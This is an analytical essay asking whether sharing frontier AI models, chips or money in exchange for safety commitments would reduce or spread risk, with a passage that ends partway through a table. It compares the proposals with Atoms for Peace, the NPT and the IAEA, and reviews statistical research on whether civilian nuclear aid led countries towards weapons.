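# Would sharing frontier AI in exchange for safety commitments reduce or spread risk?

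## The nuclear bargain and the proposals to repeat it for AI

In an access-for-safeguards bargain, a supplier gives access to a technology and the recipient accepts limits on its use and checks on compliance. In the best-known example, which began in the 1950s, the United States and later other suppliers offered nuclear reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully and to let inspectors confirm it. In recent years researchers and AI companies have proposed similar deals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country would receive advanced models, computing power or expertise, and in return would adopt safety rules and allow inspections.

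It is hard to say in advance whether such a deal makes the world safer, because the same transfer that encourages restraint also builds capability. A recipient's dependence gives the supplier leverage, because the supplier can threaten to withhold what the recipient needs if it breaks its promises. But the recipient also gains abilities, and some of them remain if the deal collapses. Engineers who learned to run a reactor abroad still know how, and a government that has copied a model keeps the copy. The effect also depends on what would have happened without a deal, since some recipients would have obtained the technology anyway, from a rival supplier or through their own work, without promising anything.

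### Atoms for Peace and the treaty that followed

The hardest step in producing both nuclear power and nuclear weapons is obtaining the right material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between three and five per cent uranium-235, and bombs typically use about ninety per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Reactors also make plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a weapon. Help with mining, enriching, using or reprocessing nuclear fuel is called fuel-cycle assistance, and it is the part of civilian nuclear work closest to weapons.

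The first American plan for dealing with this overlap, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given one international body control of the raw materials and the sole right to carry out dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, adds that worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics eroded much of the remaining support.

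In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes what the offer grew into as a grand bargain, in which countries received peaceful technology and expertise in exchange for accepting oversight and limits on weapons. It was also a Cold War strategy for keeping the American lead and containing Soviet influence. According to the paper, it unintentionally sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases.

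The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with a dual mandate. Article II of its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes the same dual mandate for an international AI agency. The IAEA was much slower to develop checks than to promote nuclear technology. Its safeguards are the declarations, inspections and technical measures used to check whether recipients use shared technology as they promised. At first they covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for inspecting a country's whole nuclear programme came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency opened.

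By then the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, had made the practice a general rule. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help anyone else get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to build or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In exchange, it kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy and gained a claim on the suppliers' equipment and knowledge. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. If a country breaks the terms, the IAEA's board can suspend assistance, ask for supplied materials back and report the country to the UN Security Council.

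*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual view in its notes that the NPT kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons. North Korea signed, left, and built them too. But that view is about the treaty as a whole and tells us little about the effect of sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Statistical studies disagree about that effect. Some find that peaceful nuclear help raised the odds of a weapons programme, while others find that inspection and dependence on that help held programmes back.

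### What there is to share in AI

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a data centre full of specialised chips adjusts those numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing the developer's safety training. Most users have only hosted access, which means that the weights stay on the supplier's computers and the supplier can log, limit or end the use. Compute refers to the chips and data centres used to train and run models.

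A supplier can take back some of these things more easily than others. It can end hosted access within minutes. It normally cannot recall chips it has sold, although it can refuse to sell the next generation. It cannot take back weights once they have left its control.

Suppliers fear the spread of dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could cause mass harm, such as carrying out major cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Diffusion is the spread of any capability to more states, firms or people, by whatever route. Some diffusion is the purpose of an access-for-safeguards bargain.

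### Proposals that trade in chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), addressed to the United States and its democratic allies, is the plan closest to Eisenhower's in name and design. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems (above all with poorer members), and acting together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. The benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to choose among these.

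To check compliance, experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections or evaluations, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would keep using intelligence and diplomacy. A country that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies in Europe and Asia accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain when O'Keefe wrote. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, made the machines that print them.

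O'Keefe acknowledges that a recipient might defect and keep the compute and the weights, in which case sharing would have undermined the non-proliferation half of the deal. Benefits therefore have to be generous enough to attract members but worth little to a member that quits. He says tools that do both may be crucial to the whole plan, but he leaves their design open. He also expects the scheme to work best where private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. It is poorly suited to a government that develops the technology for its own security or shields a national champion.

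Belfield splits the job between two institutions, as the nuclear world does. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A recipient country would be allowed to build up compute in exchange for maintaining a working system of regulation. Developers would have to notify the government before very large training runs, protect their models from theft and submit them to tests, and the country would have to keep track of its chips.

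The agency would first compare what companies publish with what they promised, then check chips remotely, and eventually visit data centres. Chip exports to a country would stop after a breach and could resume once the country had corrected it. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. His proposal is narrow, covering roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

The two plans rely on the same penalty but would look quite different to a recipient. O'Keefe's plan offers a gift. The main inducement in Belfield's is the removal of a barrier, which would be new for a country that can already buy chips freely. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large importers, as countries that might resent it. China already faced American export controls when he wrote, so the agreement would at least give it a way to have them loosened. Belfield acknowledges that his plan also assumes progress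 at the frontier will continue to come largely from more compute. He concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms could substitute for chips.

### Proposals that trade in models and money

Other plans would give recipients the use of existing models instead of chips to build or run their own. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketch a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would buy, commission or develop advanced systems and distribute them. They compare it to Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, and to the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. Its everyday purpose would be international development. They add, "more speculatively", that membership could reward countries for joining a governance regime, for instance by regulating AI more strictly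 or restricting its military use.

Monitoring would most naturally be the job of a separate body, which Ho and colleagues call an Advanced AI Governance Organization. Its methods could range from collecting self-reports to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues do not set out a schedule of penalties. Participation in the regime could be a precondition for joining the Collaborative, so a country that left the regime would presumably lose its membership too.

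Ho and colleagues worry mainly that the Collaborative would spread the technology it was meant to contain. The most powerful systems are general-purpose, and outsiders can imitate a widely used model by training another model on its outputs (distillation). The problem gets worse if the Collaborative wants to defend its members against dangerous AI, because a model capable of that would itself be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. They suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. That would protect the technology, but the bargain would then offer nothing to the states whose restraint matters most.

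A government could also strike this sort of deal without a new institution. The United States, for example, could give allied states monitored access to unreleased frontier models in exchange for steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. It could control what it supplied by offering a model one or more generations behind its best, filtering the answers, limiting the speed, and switching the service off after a breach. Its logs would record how an ally used the model, but someone would have to check by other means whether the ally was keeping its promises, because those concern laws, companies and laboratories rather than use of the model. The ally would have to worry about whether a supplier that pulls far ahead in AI would still have any reason to honour the agreement.

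*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is the fullest survey of what a supplier could offer. A supplier can share the resources for building AI (compute, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or money from profits and taxes. GovAI's summary of the report describes sharing access as relatively tractable, provided that someone guards against malicious use. Money gives recipients the most freedom but is hard to arrange, and it may do little for a country that wants a part in developing AI.

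Most of the reasons for sharing that Dennis and colleagues discuss, such as growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination, involve no bargain. The exception is the geopolitical motive, under which a supplier would tie benefits to compliance with safety protocols. They list coercion among the dangers, but note that a supplier with geopolitical aims may see the power to apply pressure as the purpose of sharing. A recipient could therefore see a contract term as coercion even though this report calls it leverage.

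They also raise the possibility that sharing is redundant, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already on sale in most countries when they wrote. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise distinguish the passive spread of AI through markets from deliberate sharing. This is a problem for an access-for-safeguards bargain, because a country will not accept inspectors in exchange for something its citizens can already buy. The supplier has to offer what the market does not, such as unreleased models, guaranteed capacity, scarce chips or the weights themselves, and several of those are riskier to share.

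*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) starts from fairness to countries that now risk exclusion. Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training and institution-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It treats safety more as a condition of fair sharing than as something the recipient gives in exchange. Like the GovAI report, it offers a set of mechanisms to choose from rather than one agreement with a named inspector and a fixed penalty. The initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* includes a proposal from a workshop at the same school to make datasets, models and connections to them widely available as public infrastructure, on the pattern of India's digital payment system. A supplier would have less to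 withdraw from a country that broke its commitments if these resources were widely available.

### Versions from 2026

The idea reached high-level politics in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May, hours before President Trump met President Xi, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member. At the start of July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a mechanism to govern the AI labs and guard against unsafe racing. He modeled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, and presented it partly as a way to spread the benefits of AI to everyone. Under such an arrangement, OpenAI would both supply access and be one of the companies supervised.

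Governments have also paired safety with availability. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, November 2026) begins with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". This wording presents safety and availability as aims that go together. A bargain is harder to agree on because it makes one conditional on the other.

A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, opposes international controls on AI outright (NIPP, 2026). It argues that China favours such controls because it intends to cheat, and that American law would hold the United States to any agreement while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. This argument concerns rivals who must take each other's word, and it is weaker for a smaller recipient whose chips or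 model access a supplier can cut off.

### The dispute over the analogy

Many critics think the nuclear comparison is misleading. A deal that permits peaceful use and forbids weapons needs a line between the two, and inspectors can check for one in uranium by measuring its enrichment. AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, as Hatz points out in the essay on Atoms for Peace. A model that finds security flaws for a company to fix will find the same flaws for an attacker.

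O'Keefe's answer is to test models for specific dangerous capabilities before release and to leave harmless models outside the scheme. Hatz suggests "if-then commitments", under which development may continue unless a test result crosses a threshold the parties set beforehand. Both proposals use a test where the nuclear regime uses a physical measurement, so the line between safe and dangerous models will be only as reliable as the test. The nuclear line also leaves a smaller safety margin than it appears to, because a plant that has enriched uranium for a reactor has already done most of the enrichment work that a bomb requires.

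AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the strategic value of a nuclear weapon is all or nothing, since even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises by degrees. If that is right, a recipient of AI could stray far from its safety commitments without doing anything as obvious as a nuclear test.

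The commentary's larger objection is that AI is harder to control than nuclear material. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that nobody else can get. AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Software can be copied without limit, and companies have commercial reasons to distribute it.

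Belfield had responded to the point about intangible software a year earlier. He accepts that a finished model may be intangible, but says that making one certainly is not. He projected from 2024 trends that a frontier training run in 2030 would draw five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, and need tens of millions of the leading chips of the day. AI chip production also has fewer suppliers than the nuclear trade. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of nuclear-exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

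This is a good defense of monitoring who trains frontier models. It is a much weaker defense of a bargain in which the supplier hands over a trained model, because the model is the part that Belfield concedes. The objection is strongest against sharing weights and much weaker against hosted access, where the weights never leave the supplier.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also object that the major powers shared a view of the nuclear threat in 1957 but share no such view of AI. Belfield replies that leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new model will supply evidence where scientists still differ. He may well be right that states agree, but agreement about the threat is not enough for a bargain. One study in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were each vulnerable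 to the other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that nothing comparable will exist for AI until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean. Test results showing that a model is dangerous cannot make two rival suppliers prefer joint restraint to winning customers from each other.

The critics' alternatives also involve a bargain. The commentary in AI Frontiers recommends bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Ho and colleagues observe that states back those standards by closing their airspace to flights from countries that lack the organisation's certification, so countries get access in exchange for compliance. Hatz, after reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history, finds that much of the nuclear comparison's usefulness does not depend on close similarity, because it is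 also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Belfield also answers the charge that the IAEA has failed and is a poor model. Most assessments, he says, judge it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. But if promoting nuclear energy also helped countries towards the bomb, then the agency's two jobs, promotion and safeguards, worked against each other, and an AI agency with the same dual mandate would have the same conflict.

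## How peaceful nuclear help made weapons programmes more likely

Until about 2009, statistical studies of why countries build nuclear weapons looked at their enemies, wealth and politics, but left out help from abroad. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) included that help and found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. The finding covered aid that exporters generally thought harmless, such as training scientists or building a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

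If he is right, better inspection would not have fully solved the problem with Atoms for Peace, because the peaceful help itself would have pushed some recipients towards the weapons they were asked to give up in return.

### How help brings a weapon within reach

Suppose a government with no intention of building a bomb signs an agreement for a research reactor. The reactor produces plutonium as it runs. The government's engineers go abroad to learn how to operate it and come home knowing how to handle irradiated fuel. The officials who buy parts for it learn which foreign firms make them and how to get an export licence. Ten years later, a hostile neighbour tests a bomb, and a minister asks what it would take to build one. Because of the reactor, the project is now cheaper, quicker and less likely to fail.

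In this account, no recipient lied to the supplier, at least at first. This makes the problem harder than ordinary cheating, because a supplier can try to refuse governments that already want a bomb but cannot screen out those that will want one only after a future war.

The training matters because much of nuclear engineering is practical skill learned by trial and error. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) gives the example of a centrifuge plant, where large metal cylinders spin at about 300 metres per second. Inexperienced engineers often cannot keep them from spinning out of control and crashing. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq tried and failed to enrich uranium with centrifuges, chemical methods, ion exchange and lasers before it settled on electromagnetic separation. It spent many billions of dollars and never got a bomb. Pakistan had an easier time with help from China, which gave it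 enrichment technology in the early 1980s and had technicians stay until the plant was fully working.

A course in reactor physics is worth much less than that, but civilian help can also include equipment that is useful for a weapon, as it did in Iran. The United States supplied Iran's nuclear programme from 1957 to 1979, while the two countries were allies. Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that the aid included a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers for separating plutonium from used fuel. The revolution of 1979 ended the alliance, but Iran kept the reactor. Between 1988 and 1992, it used fuel pellets irradiated there for secret experiments in plutonium reprocessing.

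The United States had wanted its nuclear aid to strengthen the alliance with Iran and influence Iran's policy on oil prices. Fuhrmann says this is typical, and that suppliers mostly use nuclear aid to get cooperation on something else. Such a supplier has a reason to overlook warning signs, because it would lose that cooperation if it cut off the aid.

Recipients can become suppliers. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union gave China key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and China tested a bomb in 1964. From 1981 to 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan then supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Much of this was plainly military help, so it is weak evidence against peaceful aid. But it shows how little control the first supplier keeps, since Moscow had no say in what Pakistan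 gave Libya almost forty years later.

### India's reactor and South Africa's scientists

India followed the path from reactor to crisis to bomb quite closely. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American think tank, calls Canada "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and India promised to use the reactor and the material from it only for peaceful purposes. Canada and the United States each supplied half of the initial uranium fuel, and the United States also supplied the heavy water that such a reactor needs to keep natural uranium reacting.

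India had no weapons project when Canada agreed to supply the CIRUS reactor. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and after China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, Indian scientists began work on a nuclear explosive. By then CIRUS had been running since 1960, and Indian physicists and engineers had trained at Canada's Chalk River laboratory.

India and its suppliers understood the promise of peaceful use differently. India insisted that it could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. American officials regarded a "peaceful nuclear explosion" as tantamount to a weapons capability. According to a State Department cable, Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, India had accepted the heavy water in 1956 on condition of peaceful use, and Washington had sent it a formal reminder in 1970. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents,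 describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal. The State Department cable also reports that in 1972, two years before the test, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought India could easily divert enough material for the core of a first device and pass off the missing amount as scrap or processing losses.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The test surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one. According to Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, policymakers had given the Indian programme a fairly low priority. The following month Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had been "lousy". Sharp asked what they should now tell Argentina and Egypt, which also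 wanted nuclear energy. According to the summary published with the U.S. State Department (1974) record, Kissinger evidently had no answer.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the test and tried to negotiate stronger safeguards. Martin records that it formally ended the relationship in May 1976. Canada could refuse further sales, but it could not shut down the CIRUS reactor it had already built, which ran until 2010.

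Defenders of trading access for safeguards can fairly reply that CIRUS was a bad deal. The agreement had weak checks and left "peaceful" open to argument. Mazer describes how Canada and other exporters insisted on stricter safeguards afterwards. Stricter terms would have made it harder to use CIRUS plutonium in secret, and a ban on all nuclear explosions would have removed India's legal argument.

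The South African case is harder to answer in this way. The United States trained South African scientists under a civilian cooperation programme, and one of them later led South Africa's bomb project. The country enriched uranium in its own plant, built six bombs, and dismantled them around 1990. Inspectors can count fuel rods and seal doors, but they cannot check how a physicist uses their training, and the supplier cannot take that training back.

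These cases show that peaceful nuclear help can lead to a bomb, but not how often it does. India and South Africa are discussed here because they built bombs. Many other countries accepted reactors and training without building any, and Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that the link is overstated. Estimating the odds requires comparing countries that got help with countries that did not.

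### Does the kind of help matter?

Fuhrmann made that comparison with a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. He also traced the links between aid and weapons in the programmes of India and Pakistan. *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann 2012) develops the argument at book length, drawing on the nuclear trade from 1945 to 2000. Fuhrmann reports that as countries accumulate aid, they become much more likely to want the bomb and to succeed in building it. The increase is largest if an international crisis follows the aid.

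A reactor adds more risk in a country that later gets into military disputes than in one that stays at peace. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. It fits the causal explanation well, since aid gives a country the means to build weapons and a crisis gives it a reason to. A supplier can therefore reduce the risk somewhat by considering how stable a customer's region is, although forecasts of which countries will be in a crisis in twenty years are not very reliable.

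The number of cooperation agreements is only a rough measure of how much nuclear help countries received. An agreement is a promise to work together, and some lead to far more help than others.

Kroenig studied a much narrower category, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. He counted a country as a recipient if a capable supplier helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Research reactors, power reactors, scientific exchanges and help with uranium mining do not count. He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients and six suppliers between 1945 and 2000.

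| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Type of help | Bomb by 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | Yes |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | Yes |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | No |
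| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No (first test in 2006) |

Three of the twelve had the bomb by 2000, and six other countries got it without this kind of help. Kroenig used a hazard model to allow for other differences between countries. The model estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire one in a given year. His data cover 156 countries and 5,901 country-years, and he controlled for income, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade.

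The coefficient on sensitive assistance is 2.093. In a model of this type the multiplier is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, so the yearly risk becomes about 8.1 times as high. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.641 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times. The result also depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if any one of China, Israel or Pakistan is left out, but not if any two are. Kroenig reports this and points out that only one successful recipient would then remain.

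Those three countries are also poor examples of peaceful help. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the mainland and wanted China to be better able to deter one. China gave Pakistan bomb designs. None of these suppliers was trading technology for a promise of restraint. The study is good evidence that enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and designs are very useful to a country that wants a bomb, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a supplier hands over a research reactor under inspection.

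On that narrower question, Kroenig's result points the other way from Fuhrmann's. He added a variable for whether a country had ever received foreign help in building a research or power reactor. Countries that had received such help looked less likely to acquire the bomb in every model, and the effect was statistically significant in some of them. Kroenig suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have been working, with governments giving up the weapons option in exchange for help with energy and research. In other tests, he found that treaty members were also less likely to get the bomb.

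Kroenig, Christoph Bluth, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticised Fuhrmann's work in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), which included his reply and appeared in the same journal as *Spreading Temptation*. The conflict between Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's datasets is probably the most important thing to settle. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can offer reactors freely as long as it withholds fuel-cycle plants, but if Fuhrmann is right, it has to worry about the reactors as well.

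The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig's reactor variable is yes-or-no, so a country with one small research reactor counts the same as one with decades of cooperation, while Fuhrmann's argument is about aid that accumulates. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had also all tested a bomb by 1952, before Eisenhower offered anyone a reactor. In Kroenig's data they would count as countries that got the bomb without reactor aid, which would push the estimated effect of that aid downwards for reasons unrelated to restraint. And a government with no interest in weapons has little to lose by accepting inspected reactors or joining the treaty, so some of the apparent benefit may reflect which governments signed up.

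India and South Africa also make it hard to rely on the line between sensitive and ordinary help. Neither appears in Kroenig's table, because by his definition neither CIRUS nor the training that South Africans received in the United States was sensitive. So two of the six countries that got the bomb "without help" had received civilian help that they used in a weapons programme. Kroenig concedes that the line is often fuzzy in practice. He defends it by citing fairly wide scientific agreement that enrichment and reprocessing plants are a direct danger and that other civilian technologies are relatively resistant to misuse.

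Fuhrmann's own advice is fairly similar. He wants suppliers to reconsider how willingly they help, but he sees especial promise in making customers pledge not to build enrichment or reprocessing plants after learning from the aid. He would let at least some of the reactor trade continue on that condition.

### Help from the inspectors' own agency

The agreements in Fuhrmann's data are deals between two governments. The IAEA also gives help directly, through "technical cooperation" projects that provide training, equipment and visiting experts. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied these projects in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). One might expect this aid to be the safest kind, since the IAEA also carries out the inspections.

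Brown and Kaplow found that peaceful nuclear help made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. In their introduction to the collection of articles that includes the study, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) list this among the strongly counterintuitive findings.

The IAEA's position may be part of the reason. A government that exports reactors can choose its customers with its own security in mind. The IAEA serves its member states and has a duty to promote atomic energy, and a member in good standing can claim help as its due under the treaty bargain. Refusing a project implies that the agency suspects the member of something, possibly without proof. The agency is therefore likely to approve doubtful cases.

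Careful review of proposed projects could reduce that risk. A reviewer who knows a country's earlier projects can notice when several harmless-looking requests would together give it a working knowledge of reprocessing. But review cannot deal with the future crisis in Fuhrmann's account, because there may be nothing suspicious to find when reviewers decide.

### Did the help come first?

All three studies face the same objection. Governments that want a bomb have good reason to ask for civilian help, which gives them useful technology and an innocent explanation for having it. Help and weapons programmes would then be correlated even if the help had no effect.

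Suppliers make the problem worse because they tend to help countries with dangerous enemies, which have more reason to want a bomb. In other work, Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive assistance to countries with which they share an enemy. In his data, recipients of sensitive assistance were in a lasting rivalry in 76 per cent of country-years, compared with 27 per cent for other countries.

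He tried to correct for this by matching each observation of a recipient with an observation of a similar country that had received no such help. After matching, the shares in a lasting rivalry were 77 and 74 per cent, and the two groups were also close on income, industry, alliances, regime and trade. The estimated effect grew to roughly thirteen times the risk. But matching removes only the differences that a researcher has measured, and his variables don't include how badly a government wants the bomb. Israel, which had gone to France for a bomb, could still be matched with a country that had a similar income and rivalry but may not have wanted one.

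In the same article, Kroenig repeated the analysis with only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, so that every country in the comparison wanted the bomb at least enough to work on it. The yearly chance of success was still about 4.4 times as high with sensitive help as without it. This estimate is smaller and less certain than the original, as one would expect if part of the original effect came from wanting the bomb. The test also cannot show whether aid makes countries want a bomb, because every country in this group already wanted one.

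Fuhrmann defends his argument by pointing to the order of events. If the dangerous sequence is aid followed by a crisis, a desire for weapons cannot fully explain the aid. India fits this sequence because it got its reactor agreement seven years before its war with China. But military rivalries usually begin long before the crisis that makes them famous, and a far-sighted government may build up civilian nuclear skills in case a crisis comes.

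Brown and Kaplow's finding is open to the same doubt, since a government with a secret weapons plan can ask the IAEA for help as easily as it can ask a foreign supplier. One way to test for this is to use a time lag, comparing a country's weapons activity with the help it received in earlier years. If a weapons programme prompts the requests for help, they should come after it starts, so earlier help should not be a result of the programme. The lag addresses this simplest form of reverse causation, but not the case of a government that plans years ahead and makes its civilian requests first because they attract less attention. Because of secrecy, researchers may also date the start of a programme later than when a few officials decided on it.

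A supplier's best response depends on which of these accounts is true. If aid creates the temptation to build weapons, even an honest applicant is a risk, and it makes sense to offer help that leaves the recipient with little capability it could use for weapons. If the temptation comes first, the supplier needs to find out who is asking and why, and a request for fuel-cycle help is itself a reason for suspicion.

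Refusing help can also be useful when the applicant already wants a bomb. From the 1960s Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both refused. Kroenig cites Egypt as a country that failed because it could not find a supplier, although his own table lists French help with reprocessing in 1980. That help was far less than France gave Israel, and Egypt never built a bomb.

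## How inspection and dependence held weapons programmes back

Fuhrmann and Miller both treat a civilian nuclear programme as a head start on a bomb. But Miller argues that a programme large enough to generate electricity also makes a bomb harder to build, because foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors watch it closely and foreign suppliers can withhold the fuel and equipment it needs. In his view, these political obstacles roughly cancel the technical gain, so countries with nuclear power have been no more likely to build weapons than countries without it.

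Suppliers created both restraints deliberately. American officials worried from the start that reactors would spread the bomb, so they pressed for inspections and export rules. Miller suggests that the worry was therefore partly a "self-defeating prophecy". If he is right, peaceful nuclear trade is safe only while someone keeps inspecting and is willing to cut off supplies.

### Watched and dependent

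Suppose a government that wants a bomb considers building power reactors as cover. The reactors would give it trained engineers, plutonium and an excuse to buy equipment. They would also bring in foreign contractors for years, and intelligence agencies could recruit some of them. Satellites would have sites to photograph. IAEA inspectors would visit, either because the country had joined the NPT or because the supplier insisted.

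If the government then asked for an enrichment or reprocessing plant, foreign analysts would wonder why, since such plants rarely make economic sense for a country with only a few reactors. In the 1970s the United States objected to planned sales of these plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards.

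A government may therefore do better to hide its weapons programme. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest skills could build its own centrifuges without a reactor, and that most countries that did so escaped detection.

The other restraint is dependence on imported fuel. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that broke its promises could lose goodwill and also the fuel it needed to generate electricity. It could enrich its own uranium instead, but that would attract the suspicion it wanted to avoid. India's CIRUS reactor gave Canada much less leverage because it ran on natural uranium and needed no enriched fuel from abroad.

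Suppliers later extended their demands. From 1978, American law required customers to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

### Miller's tests

Miller counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor, not just a research reactor, in operation or under construction. For weapons programmes, he uses data from the political scientist Christopher Way, in which a country counts as pursuing the bomb once it takes an important step such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

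| Miller's comparison | With nuclear power | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
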